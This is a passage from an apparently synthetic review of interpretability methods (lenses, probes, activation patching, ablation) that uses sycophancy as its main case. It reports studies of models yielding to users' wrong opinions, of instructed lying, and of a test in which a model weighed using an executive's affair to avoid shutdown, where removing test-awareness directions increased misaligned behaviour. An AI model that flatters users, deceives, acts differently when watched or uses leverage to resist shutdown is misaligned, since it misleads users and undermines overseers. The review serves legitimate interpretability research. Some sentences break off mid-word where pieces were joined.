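The same doubt applies to their finding that easy words settle early. In Pythia and Llama3, predicted determiners such as "the" first reached the top around layer 5 on average, compared with roughly layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. But if a lens ranks frequent words highly by default, it will be right early whenever the model's prediction is a frequent word. Counting the last time a token enters the top ranks gave a similar order, but this doesn't remove the doubt, because a frequent word that starts there by default can stay there when it is the right answer.

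Gupta and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments are stronger evidence because one part doesn't use a lens. In the tuned lens readings, the permitted answers rose to the top in the first half of the model, and later layers chose between them. To check this, they took the state at the answer position from a prompt about sentiment and inserted it at the same layer of a run on a knowledge question with options A to D. Pythia still answered with a letter when the swap was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was at a later one. The tuned lens predicted the depth of this change well in three models but not in Llama3-8B, where the top readings included "neutral", which wasn't an option.

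The swap shows by which layer the answer position encodes what kind of answer is required. After an early swap, later attention heads can still fetch the options from the question, much as layer 8 fetches the harm signal in the toy model, so the experiment doesn't identify which layers determine whether the answer is A or B.

The layer where a model recalls a fact depends on which token of the answer the researcher examines. When Pythia gave correct three-token answers, the first token became the top-ranked token around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens can be easier to predict because the earlier ones are already in the text. For example, "City" is easy to predict after "New" and "York".

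### How far different readouts agree

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to find when a model settles on an answer during written reasoning. They counted the model as committed once the lens gave the correct answer token a probability above 0.3. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, this measure and the written text agreed on whether the model had reached the answer in only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the lens reading barely changed while the model went on writing.

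They checked the logit lens against Patchscopes, a method that inserts a saved state into a separate prompt and reads the model's continuation as a description of it. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle depth and 74.7% at the final layer. In almost all the disagreements, Patchscopes detected the answer and the logit lens didn't. The reverse happened on 0.0% of steps at middle depth and 1.5% at the final layer. The tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in each of four combinations of model and benchmark.

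Li and colleagues take this to mean that the logit lens is a conservative test for commitment. Its agreement with the tuned lens is weaker support than the percentage suggests, because both use the same unembedding and a yes-or-no label hides differences in probability. The comparison with Patchscopes matters more for identifying the layer at which commitment occurs, since Patchscopes would place it earlier in many cases. But Patchscopes also runs further layers on the inserted state, and those layers may finish a computation that was incomplete when the researcher saved the state.

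### Probes and their controls

A lens can show only what the vocabulary can express as a next token. A probe can look for any property with labeled examples. The usual form is

P(property) = σ(w_ℓ·h_ℓ + k_ℓ)

where σ converts a score into a probability between 0 and 1, and training fits the weights w_ℓ and the constant k_ℓ separately for each layer. Equal accuracy at layers 10 and 20 therefore doesn't mean that both layers use the same direction. It means that some direction separates the examples at each.

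Because a probe is trained on labels, one with enough freedom can learn the task itself instead of finding a result that the model has already computed. The tuned lens avoids this risk because it doesn't use labels. To check for the problem, researchers commonly train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If the difference is small, the probe may just be good at memorizing. Researchers also need to test the probe on examples with new topics and wording, and compare it with a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. If that classifier does as well, the probe's success provides little evidence about the model's processing.

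Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, show how much a model's state can contain beyond what its task requires. They showed three vision-language models a picture of simple objects and asked a question with a one-word answer, such as whether there was a blue sphere. They kept all questions about one image in the same data split, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing an image from training. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the sphere's size and material and the number and colors of the other objects, none of which the question asked about. Accuracy was close to perfect for nearly all of these properties. They stress that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it.

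### Truth and deception by depth

Fedzechkina and colleagues cite studies that used a model's internal states to determine whether a statement was true, and others that recovered the correct answer when the model had given a false one. The same objection applies to both.

Since information normally stays in the residual stream, the simplest expectation is that a probe's accuracy rises across layers and then levels off, as with the harm probe in the toy model. The highest point on the plateau may be only noise, so it would be a mistake to name it as the location of truth. If the probe is nearly perfect at every layer, as in Chameleon-7B, the curve doesn't show at which layer the information appeared. A clear fall after a peak is more informative, because it means that later layers removed the information or changed it into a form that the probe can't separate.

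Belrose and colleagues found such a fall for correct answers, using the tuned lens instead of a probe. Extending work by Halawi and colleagues, they gave models prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. On a test of sentence comprehension, the accuracy of the lens on BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models peaked at roughly 0.40 to 0.45 at an early layer, then fell to chance at the last. The correct answer was therefore easier to read partway through the models than in their output. The later layers may have been continuing the pattern of the wrong examples, as next-token predictors learn to do, so the fall is not clear evidence that the models knew the truth and suppressed it.

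Ordinary mistakes are less closely related to the layer at which a model settles on its answer. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) tracked the tuned-lens probability of the chosen answer in five models on 11 multiple-choice datasets. The probability jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later, but 80% of the correlations between error and depth were below 0.3. The depth at which a model settles is therefore a poor warning sign of false answers in general. Deception could still have a distinct pattern, since a wrong answer isn't the same as a lie.

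The Jacobian lens gives some evidence about deception itself, from a test in which an AI assistant could use an executive's affair to prevent its own shutdown. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the readings included "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words about being in a test, the model could show misaligned behavior that it otherwise had not, so in this case the readable signal did affect what the model did. In another model, which training had made prone to writing malicious code, the readings included "secretly" and "trick".

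These readings became coherent only about a third of the way through the model. This doesn't show that deception begins there, because the lens finds little of any kind in earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently practiced misaligned behavior might never appear in the lens, so a reading without signs of deception doesn't rule it out.

### What an onset layer establishes

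An onset layer is usually the first layer where a readout passes some threshold. A stricter version, which Kim and colleagues call prediction depth, is the layer where the final answer becomes the top prediction and remains so in every later layer. Both depend on the readout. Belrose and colleagues compared prediction depth with how late in training Pythia-12B had learned each example. On a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. Examples learned late therefore tended to settle in later layers when measured with the tuned lens, but in earlier layers when measured with the logit lens.

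The layer where a lens starts to give coherent readings is more credible as a real transition in the model if a measurement that doesn't use a lens shows a change there too. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and tracked how the state at that position changed. In early layers, the state changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The Jacobian lens also begins to give coherent readings at about that layer, so something in the model seems to change there, though the experiment covers only the interpretation of an ambiguous word.

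With good controls, an onset layer is the latest layer at which the information could have arrived. If a probe can read a harm signal at the last token after layer 12, the signal had reached that position by then. It may have arrived earlier in a form that the probe can't detect. Layer 12 may also have copied it from another token, where much earlier layers computed it. And the model may never use the signal, just as it may not use the colors of background objects when answering a question about a sphere.

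A probe may also detect something other than the behavior it is meant to predict. For example, a probe trained to predict refusal can succeed by detecting harmful requests if the model refuses every harmful request in the data. Testing it on harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that the model refuses would separate the two. If the probe still predicts which of these requests the model refuses, it has found more than harmfulness, but finding out whether the model uses that signal requires changing the signal and running the model again.

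## Swapping activations between runs, with sycophancy as the main case

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a signal by changing it partway through a run. A researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks how the output changes. The model produced the inserted values itself, so they are usually more realistic than zeros or random noise. The patched run may still combine activations that no real prompt would produce together.

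### One swap, step by step

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the method with landmarks. To find out where a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation at a chosen site, such as the output of one attention head or the whole residual stream after one layer.
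2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but put the saved activation in place of the one at that site. Later layers respond to the new value as they normally would.
3. Compare the answer with that of an ordinary Colosseum run. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the site carries information that matters for the answer.

The two prompts share their wording and ask for the same kind of answer, so they differ almost only in the landmark. If the prompts were less similar, the swap would also carry over their other differences. The site also includes a token position. Most of the experiments below swap activations only at the last token, where the model predicts the next token.

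For sycophancy, one prompt contains a user's wrong opinion and the other doesn't. Copying activations at one site from the run without the opinion into the run with it tests whether the model's agreement depends on what the opinion changed there. Copying in the other direction tests whether that change is enough to make the model agree. The two tests can give different results because a change can be necessary for agreement without being sufficient, or the reverse.

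### Scoring a swap

Suppose a model answers "helium" on a plain prompt and "hydrogen" after the user suggests it. Let Δ be the logit of "helium" minus the logit of "hydrogen". With the opinion run as the target, meaning the run that receives the swap, the usual score is the normalized logit difference:

score = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_plain − Δ_target)

A score of 0 means the swap left Δ unchanged, and 1 means it restored Δ to its value in the plain run. If Δ is 5 in the plain run, −3 in the opinion run and 1 after the swap, the score is (1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.5. The model answers "helium" again because Δ is now positive. But if Δ is 2 in the plain run and −6 in the opinion run, a score of 0.5 leaves it at −2, and the model still answers "hydrogen". Researchers therefore have to report separately what share of answers flipped.

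Some studies use probabilities instead, but the same change in Δ can change a probability by very different amounts. With only two possible answers, a fall in Δ from 5 to 3 lowers the probability of "helium" from 99.3% to 95.3%, while a fall from 1 to −1 lowers it from 73% to 27%. A small early effect can therefore show up in the logits several layers before it is visible in the probabilities.

### Swapping a state or a contribution

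As in the toy model, swapping the state after a layer also replaces everything that earlier layers added at that position. If both prompts end in the same token, a swap there before the first layer changes nothing and scores 0, while a swap after the last layer copies in the other run's final state and scores 1. These two scores are the same for any behavior, so the informative part of the curve is where it rises.

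To test one layer, a researcher swaps only its contribution:

new h_ℓ = h_ℓ(opinion) − c_ℓ(opinion) + c_ℓ(plain)

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, did both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They selected 400 humanities questions that the model answered correctly with a probability above 0.8, then added replies from three other models that all argued for the same wrong answer. This pressure lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.764. Swapping in the state from the unpressured run had no effect at layers 10 to 12. It recovered 0.289 at layer 14, about 0.67 at layer 16, and nearly the whole loss at layer 18 or later.

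Swapping only a layer's contribution gives quite different results from swapping the whole state. Attention alone recovered 0.230 at layer 14 and 0.547 at layer 17, while the MLPs had no measurable effect at either layer. At layer 16, swapping either the attention or the MLP contribution made the correct answer less likely, even though the state at that layer recovered 0.67. All of that recovery came from earlier layers. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that layers 15 to 18 mostly pass on a signal from earlier layers, but the result for layer 17 doesn't fit that description.

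Like the recorded neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example, the attention output copied in at layer 17 also reflects what earlier layers did in the unpressured run.

### How a stated opinion reaches the answer

Researchers used patching on dishonesty before they turned to sycophancy. In *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), Campbell, Ren and Guo told Llama-2-70B-chat to lie about true-or-false statements, then copied activations from honest runs into lying ones. Doing this for 46 attention heads across five layers was enough to make the model answer honestly. Since the model was told to lie, these heads may carry an instruction about how to answer and may play little part when a model misleads someone unprompted.

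*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* separates the user's opinion reaching the last token from the model choosing an answer, two events that a single patching curve mixes together. It uses four-choice science questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test. In the opinion prompt, the user names a wrong option, as in "I believe the answer is (B)". Both prompts end with the start of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the letter of the model's answer.

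The experiment used only questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly on the plain prompt but answered with the user's wrong option on the opinion prompt. Of the questions the model reliably knew, 32.8% met this condition for at least one wrong option. The results cover only these questions, each paired with the wrong option that had the largest effect on the model.

The logit lens showed no preference among the four letters through layer 16 (the study numbers the 32 layers from 0). From layer 17 on, the correct answer rose in the plain run and the user's answer rose in the opinion run. But when the researchers copied the last token's state from the plain run into the opinion run, the score began to rise around layer 12. So the opinion had already changed the last token's state before the logit lens showed any effect, in a form that the unembedding can't turn into a letter.

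That early rise could also mean that the model starts choosing a letter at layer 12 on every prompt, but in a form the lens can't read. To rule this out, the researchers made a third prompt with no opinion and swapped the labels of two options, so that the correct text moved from D to B, for example. The model's letter then changes from D to B, as it does under the user's influence, but this time B is right. When they copied the plain run's state into this run, the score stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. The model therefore starts choosing the letter at layer 17, and what arrives from layer 12 onward is specific to the opinion.

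The layer found with this control doesn't depend much on the cut-off. The researchers took the last layer with a median score below 0.1, and any cut-off between 0.050 and 0.131 would have given the same result in all three models they tested.

They then swapped the output of each of Llama's 1,024 attention heads separately and compared the effects in the opinion run and the label-swapped run. For heads after layer 16, the two effects had a correlation of 0.85, so the same heads seem to retrieve the answer whether or not the user has misled the model. For earlier heads the correlation was only 0.26, but this is weak evidence that they act differently in the two runs, because hardly anything before layer 17 affects the label-swapped run. The better evidence is that a few early heads had a large effect when there was a user opinion to pass on. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest cut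 the rate of agreement with the user from 100% of the selected questions to 13.5%.

These early "opinion heads" might just copy a letter from the prompt. The researchers tested this with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without lettered options, and 8 of the 10 strongest heads were the same. The overlap was also 8 of 10 when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for instance by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. It was again 8 of 10 when the user proposed the wrong answer only after the model had given the right one.

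The opinion heads seem to carry something closer to a pointer than to the answer itself. When the researchers moved head outputs between unrelated trivia questions, the late heads' outputs made the first question's wrong answer more likely on the second. The opinion heads' outputs had about a fifth of that effect, as one would expect if later layers have to look up what those outputs refer to in the original prompt.

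Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B go through the same two stages, though at different depths. The choice of letter begins at layer 18 of 32 in Mistral and layer 28 of 42 in Gemma. The user's opinion is also spread over more heads than in Llama. Replacing the ten strongest heads left agreement at 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma, whereas replacing only four had a larger effect in Llama. So a finding that a few heads carry the user's opinion in one model may hold only partly in another.

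All these swaps were at the last token, so they can't show which layers first process the opinion where the user states it. In the description test, the model also has to connect "lightest and most abundant element" with hydrogen, which may happen at the opinion's own tokens or after the pointer has arrived. The opinion heads are therefore like layer 8 in the toy model, which fetches a harm signal computed elsewhere.

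### "Are you sure?" involves other heads

The user can also express doubt without suggesting an answer, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With this prompt, only 4 of Llama's 10 strongest early heads matched those for a stated opinion, and the correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.27. The comparison is slightly confounded, because the researchers copied activations from the model's first answer into its second, and those two points in the conversation differ in more than the user's doubt. But they used the same procedure when the user proposed an answer in the second turn, and 8 of the 10 heads matched, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the lower overlap.

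Several of the heads specific to bare doubt encode the original correct answer in the second turn. A probe can't show whether a head promotes or suppresses an answer, but the swaps suggest suppression, since the correct answer became more likely when these heads' output after the user's doubt was replaced. The evidence comes mainly from Llama. Gemma changed its answer under bare doubt so rarely (0.8% of questions) that only 12 examples were usable, too few to analyze its heads.

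*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* concerns this second kind of sycophancy, in two smaller models, and uses probes and steering instead of patching. The researchers asked questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, then expressed doubt. They pushed activations away from the direction that their probes associated with giving in, and counted how often a correct first answer became wrong:

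| Where the push was applied | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

The probe on Gemma's residual stream was almost perfect at layer 15, but pushing along residual-stream directions didn't help Gemma at all. In Llama, pushing the MLP or the residual stream did no better than pushing the heads in a random direction. Only pushing the heads clearly improved the results, and the most informative heads were in the middle layers.

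The heads with the most accurate probes also attended more to the user's disagreement than the heads with the least accurate probes did. But the researchers measured attention from the part of the reply that begins with phrases like "You are absolutely right", so the model had often started to give in by then. These heads may be continuing a shift toward agreement that other heads started.

### One model, several layer numbers

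Two other studies examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the tracing study. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) added a wrong opinion to MMLU questions and found that seven models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed this rate by at most 4.4%. In Llama, the logit-lens readings for runs with and without the opinion separated around layers 16 to 19, which matches the other lens results.

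Wang and colleagues then looked for a second, deeper stage by measuring how much the lens's predictions differed between the two runs at each layer. In Llama, they report that this difference peaks at layer 23 in one passage and at layer 32 in another. They swapped activations at layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen2.5-7B. Copying the plain state into the opinion run reduced Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. They take this as proof that late representations cause sycophancy.

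Layer 32 is the end of the model, however, and Qwen, with 28 layers, doesn't have one. A swap that late copies in the other run's answer, and it would have the same effect for arithmetic, refusal or any other behavior. The growing distance between the lens's predictions isn't strong evidence of a second stage either, because two predictions that favor different answers move apart as each becomes more confident.

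Kumarappan and Mujoo also found the change at layer 17 with the lens, but their state swaps started to work at layer 14 rather than layer 12. The prompts and scores differ. They measured the probability of the correct answer, which barely moves while the wrong answer has a large lead, so part of the two-layer gap may come from the metric. They did not run a control like the label swap. If Llama chooses its answer at the same depth on their prompts, the attention effect at layer 14 reflects the arrival of the other models' claim, and the larger effect at layer 17 reflects the choice of answer.

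Their results also show how easily an onset layer can shift. When a single user insisted on a wrong answer, the lens onset was at layer 27 for humanities questions but at layer 16 for science questions involving calculation. The pressure changed 44.0% of the humanities answers and 65.5% of the science answers. Their onset is the first layer where the average gap between the wrong and the right answer passes a small threshold for three layers in a row. If most answers didn't change, the average will pass the threshold late or not at all, so the 11-layer difference may largely reflect how many answers changed. State swaps on 50 of the science questions produced most of their effect within layers 14 to 18, as they had with the three models' replies. The tracing study avoids the averaging problem by keeping only questions where the answer changes.

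| Study | Model | Method | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* | Llama-3.1-8B | Logit lens | From 17 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | State swap, opinion | From about 12 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | State swap, label control | From 17 |
| | Mistral-7B | State swap, label control | From 18 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | State swap, label control | From 28 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Logit lens | 16–19 |
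| | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | State swap at one chosen layer | 32, 27 |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Llama-3.1-8B | Logit lens, three models' replies | 17 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | State swap | 14–18 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | Attention swap | 14 and 17 |
| *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* | Gemma-3-4B | Probe on the state | Peak at 15 |
| | Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B | Steering | A few middle-layer heads |

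Some studies number layers from 0 and others from 1, so a one-layer difference between their results may reflect only the numbering. Apart from the swaps at layer 32, the results for Llama-3.1-8B are compatible. The opinion arrives somewhere in layers 12 to 16, and the answer follows, starting at about layer 17.

Researchers agree less about what happens between those points. Kumarappan and Mujoo argue that pressure mainly suppresses the model's ordinary reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder to reset features at layer 19 to their normal values, and nearly all the benefit came from restoring features that pressure had weakened. But layer 19 comes after the answer has started to form, so the weakened features could be a result of the model's wrong choice. The reset also lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 21.9 percentage points but raised that of the correct one by only 3.5.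 This would look like a recovery on a score based on those two answers alone, although most of the probability lost by the wrong answer went to the other two options.

The role of training is also unclear. Most of the strongest opinion heads in the tracing study already existed in the base version of Llama, before instruction tuning. Instruction tuning more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest, but hardly changed the heads that retrieve answers. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models' answers flipped at least as often as those of the instruction-tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. Both results can be true, since a stronger opinion signal need not flip more answers if the model is also more confident in the right answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo also infer flips from the model's internal state rather than counting its answers directly. They count a question as flipped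 if the state at layer 25 is closer to the typical state for the wrong answer than to that for the right one.

### Swapping states between two models

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, swaps activations between two models instead of two prompts. Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version have the same 16 layers, so a state from one fits into the other. For 80 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, in which human raters had preferred one response to the other, Chaudhury measured

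M = log p(preferred response) − log p(rejected response)

and recorded how much M rose in the base model after a swap from the tuned one. The rise was concentrated in the middle of the model, above all at layer 8, with little effect in early and late layers. Chaudhury concludes that human preferences occupy a small set of directions in the middle layers.

Because these swaps replace whole states, the peak shows at most that the relevant difference had built up by layer 8. The weak effect of late swaps is also puzzling. If the swap covers every token, a swap after the last layer gives the base model the tuned model's finished states, and M should be close to the tuned model's own value. Little change there would mean that the two models barely differ on M. A large rise at layer 8 would then result from joining the first half of the tuned model to the second half of the base model, and neither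 model would produce it on its own.

A second analysis, which Chaudhury presents as confirmation, is weaker. It predicts the rise in M from the distance between the two models' states at each layer, using a regression (LASSO) that sets most coefficients to zero. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, −0.18, so the effect was smaller for pairs where the models differed more at that layer. LASSO also tends to keep only one of several correlated variables, and distances at neighboring layers are probably correlated. With 80 pairs, the choice of layer 8 over layer 7 or 9 could easily be chance.

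In another test, Chaudhury inserted states recorded while the tuned model processed the preferred response, which raised M. Inserting states from the rejected response lowered it. But these states also contain information about the words of the response, which could make that response more likely without representing a preference for it.

The paper doesn't make clear which kind of training it studied. The abstract refers to preference optimization, a figure labels the tuned model "DPO" (direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses), and the method section describes supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses. A comparison of the base model with the final model includes every training step in between, so it can't show that any one of them caused the effect. Chaudhury acknowledges that the study covers only one pair of models and a small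 part of one dataset.

### When a patched direction is misleading

A head or an MLP carries many kinds of information at once, so researchers often want to swap a single direction and leave the rest alone. If a is the activation from the source run, b the one in the target run and v a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

b + (a·v − b·v) v

One way to find v is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains v until the swap changes the model's output as intended. Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction found this way can produce the intended change without being part of the mechanism the model normally uses.

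Their toy network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. To copy the input 5 into a run with the input 1, a researcher can swap the third number, which gives (1, 0, 5) and the intended output, 5. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though the third number, the only one that normally affects the output, hasn't changed.

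This works because the direction combines two numbers. The first differs between the runs but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0. The swap turns the difference in the first into a change in the second. If those two numbers made up a component, replacing the whole component would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1, so the direction would seem to matter even though the component does nothing.

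Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John hands something to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had given that MLP a negligible role in the task. They argue that such directions probably exist in any MLP between two parts of the model that communicate through the residual stream. DAS could therefore identify an MLP merely because it lies between the layers that perform the task. They consider directions in the residual stream less prone to this problem, and confirmed one there with further experiments.

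Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the phenomenon is probably common, but they reject the word "illusion". They see it as a fact about how networks represent information that a method should be able to find. The toy network can also be described as computing x − x + x, with two copies of the input that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain pairs of signals that cancel perfectly.

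The two groups also disagree about how to detect a misleading direction. Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that can't affect the component's output, then swap along the rest. If the effect shrinks a lot, they suspect an illusion. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third number in the toy network, which both groups regard as the right answer. The output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject a correct explanation.

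That result depends on the length of the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than the patching formula assumes. Wu and colleagues note that the original implementation rescales the vector to length 1, and they expect rescaling to make the problem worse. In this example, rescaling removes the problem, because the swap then gives exactly 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, since only one direction matters in a network with a single output. We therefore can't use this toy network to tell whether the test works.

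Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence. Swapping along the MLP directions produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 answers correctly 91.6% of the time on the original task. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on the drop in logit difference, which can be large even when few answers change. Wu and colleagues take the 4.2% to mean that the search found no relevant structure in those MLPs.

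The head and state swaps in the sycophancy studies avoid this dispute because they replace whole activations and don't search for a direction. A researcher who relies on a trained direction can swap the whole component as a check. If swapping the whole component has no effect but swapping along the direction does, either two signals inside the component cancel out or the search has found a route that the model doesn't normally use.

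## Removing layers and components, and how the rest of the model compensates

Ablation, a cruder method than patching, removes a component's contribution and measures how much of the behavior remains. The later layers still run, and some of them change their output in response, often making up for part of the loss. The result therefore reflects both the component's contribution and how the rest of the model responds to its removal.

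### Three ways to remove a component

Later layers expect a vector from every component, so removing one means putting some other vector in its place:

- Zero ablation inserts zeros.
- Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a set of reference prompts.
- Resample ablation inserts its output on another prompt, often a random one.

Replacing a component's output with zeros can disrupt later layers, which may rely on its average output as a constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results with zeros and used means instead. They studied GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John sentences described earlier, which mention John twice and should end with "Mary". Replacing an output with its mean removes only the information that varies across the reference prompts. If every reference prompt repeated a name, the mean would still include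 the fact that a name was repeated, which is information the model needs for this task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with one it produced on another prompt, but a single donor prompt can make the answer more or less likely by chance. Researchers have to average over many donors for a stable result.

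### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use two terms from causal inference. The direct effect of an ablation is the change in the output if every other component keeps writing what it wrote in the normal run. The total effect is the change if later components respond to their new input. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two:

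self-repair = total change in the logit − direct change in the logit

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

An ordinary ablation measures only the total effect, which can be small for several reasons. The component may do nothing, a backup may replace it (as layer 16 replaces layer 12 in the toy model), or a later component may erase what it writes. McGrath and colleagues illustrate erasure with an output y = x + f, where f is the later component's response to x. If f = −x, then y is 0 with or without x, so removing x changes nothing even though both components were active.

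A large total effect is poor evidence that a component computes the behavior, because the component may only carry a signal from elsewhere, or removing it may damage the model in general. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that removing the first layer made GPT-2 and Pythia models extremely uncertain about the next token. They regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors. A model in that state would lose any behavior, including refusal and grammar. Milder general damage is harder to recognize, so an ablation study also needs to measure the effect on unrelated text.

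### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the Mary-and-John task to 26 attention heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend to "Mary" from the last token and copy it to the output. Removing all three lowered the logit difference between the two names by only 5%, because other heads, including eight identified as backup name movers, took over the copying. In the intact model, only four of the eight closely resembled name movers. Of the others, two copied both names equally, one favored "John", and one followed the subjects of clauses.

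The researchers suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favors spare capacity. But McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without dropout. Using 1,209 prompts about facts, they ablated the attention part and the MLP of each of the model's 32 layers separately and added up the resulting changes in the direct effects of all later components. These changes restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers, where the response was strongest.

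The 70% combines two kinds of response. In one, called the Hydra effect, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than before. In the other, late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the most likely token lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was gone. Attention accounted for more of the response after early ablations, and the MLPs accounted for nearly all of it when layer 23 was ablated. Only the extra attention output resembles a backup, because the MLPs don't replace the lost signal but have less to counteract.

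Compensation also changes which layers look important. Except in the late layers, a layer's direct effect correlated poorly with its total effect, the damage from ablating it. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects, as expected if they prepare information for later layers.

### Repair as a side effect

Whole-layer ablation on one type of prompt could exaggerate self-repair. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single heads in several model families, on ordinary training text. They still found self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens it was larger than the head's original effect, so the model predicted the right token better without the head. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all this.

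One of the mechanisms they found is normalization, which divides the residual stream by its overall size S before the unembedding. Removing a head usually makes the stream a little smaller, so the division amplifies everything that is left. If S′ is the size after the ablation and no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct change

If the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization repairs roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only a rough indication. The repair also depends on the type of ablation. On the tokens where one Pythia-160M head mattered most, the residual stream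 shrank 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation, and always with zero ablation.

They also traced the MLP response to small groups of neurons. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one late head replaced at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens where the head was most active. But the neurons that compensate differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

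More speculatively, the researchers suggest that a model may refine its prediction step by step, much as some residual networks refine an estimate from block to block. If an early head leaves a task undone, the signal that the task is needed stays in the residual stream, and a later head with the same ability can respond to it. The backup name movers support this idea, because they began copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But some heads, including those that continue repeated patterns, don't seem to be repairable in this way.

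Because repair is usually incomplete, the most important components still tend to stand out, as the four strongest opinion heads did in Llama.

### The dose law

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair follows a simple rule, and that ordinary ablations obscure it because they disturb each prompt by a different amount. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it claimed. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's.

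Let a be a neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 is the same for both statements, while the difference Δ = a′ − a depends on which one is true. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

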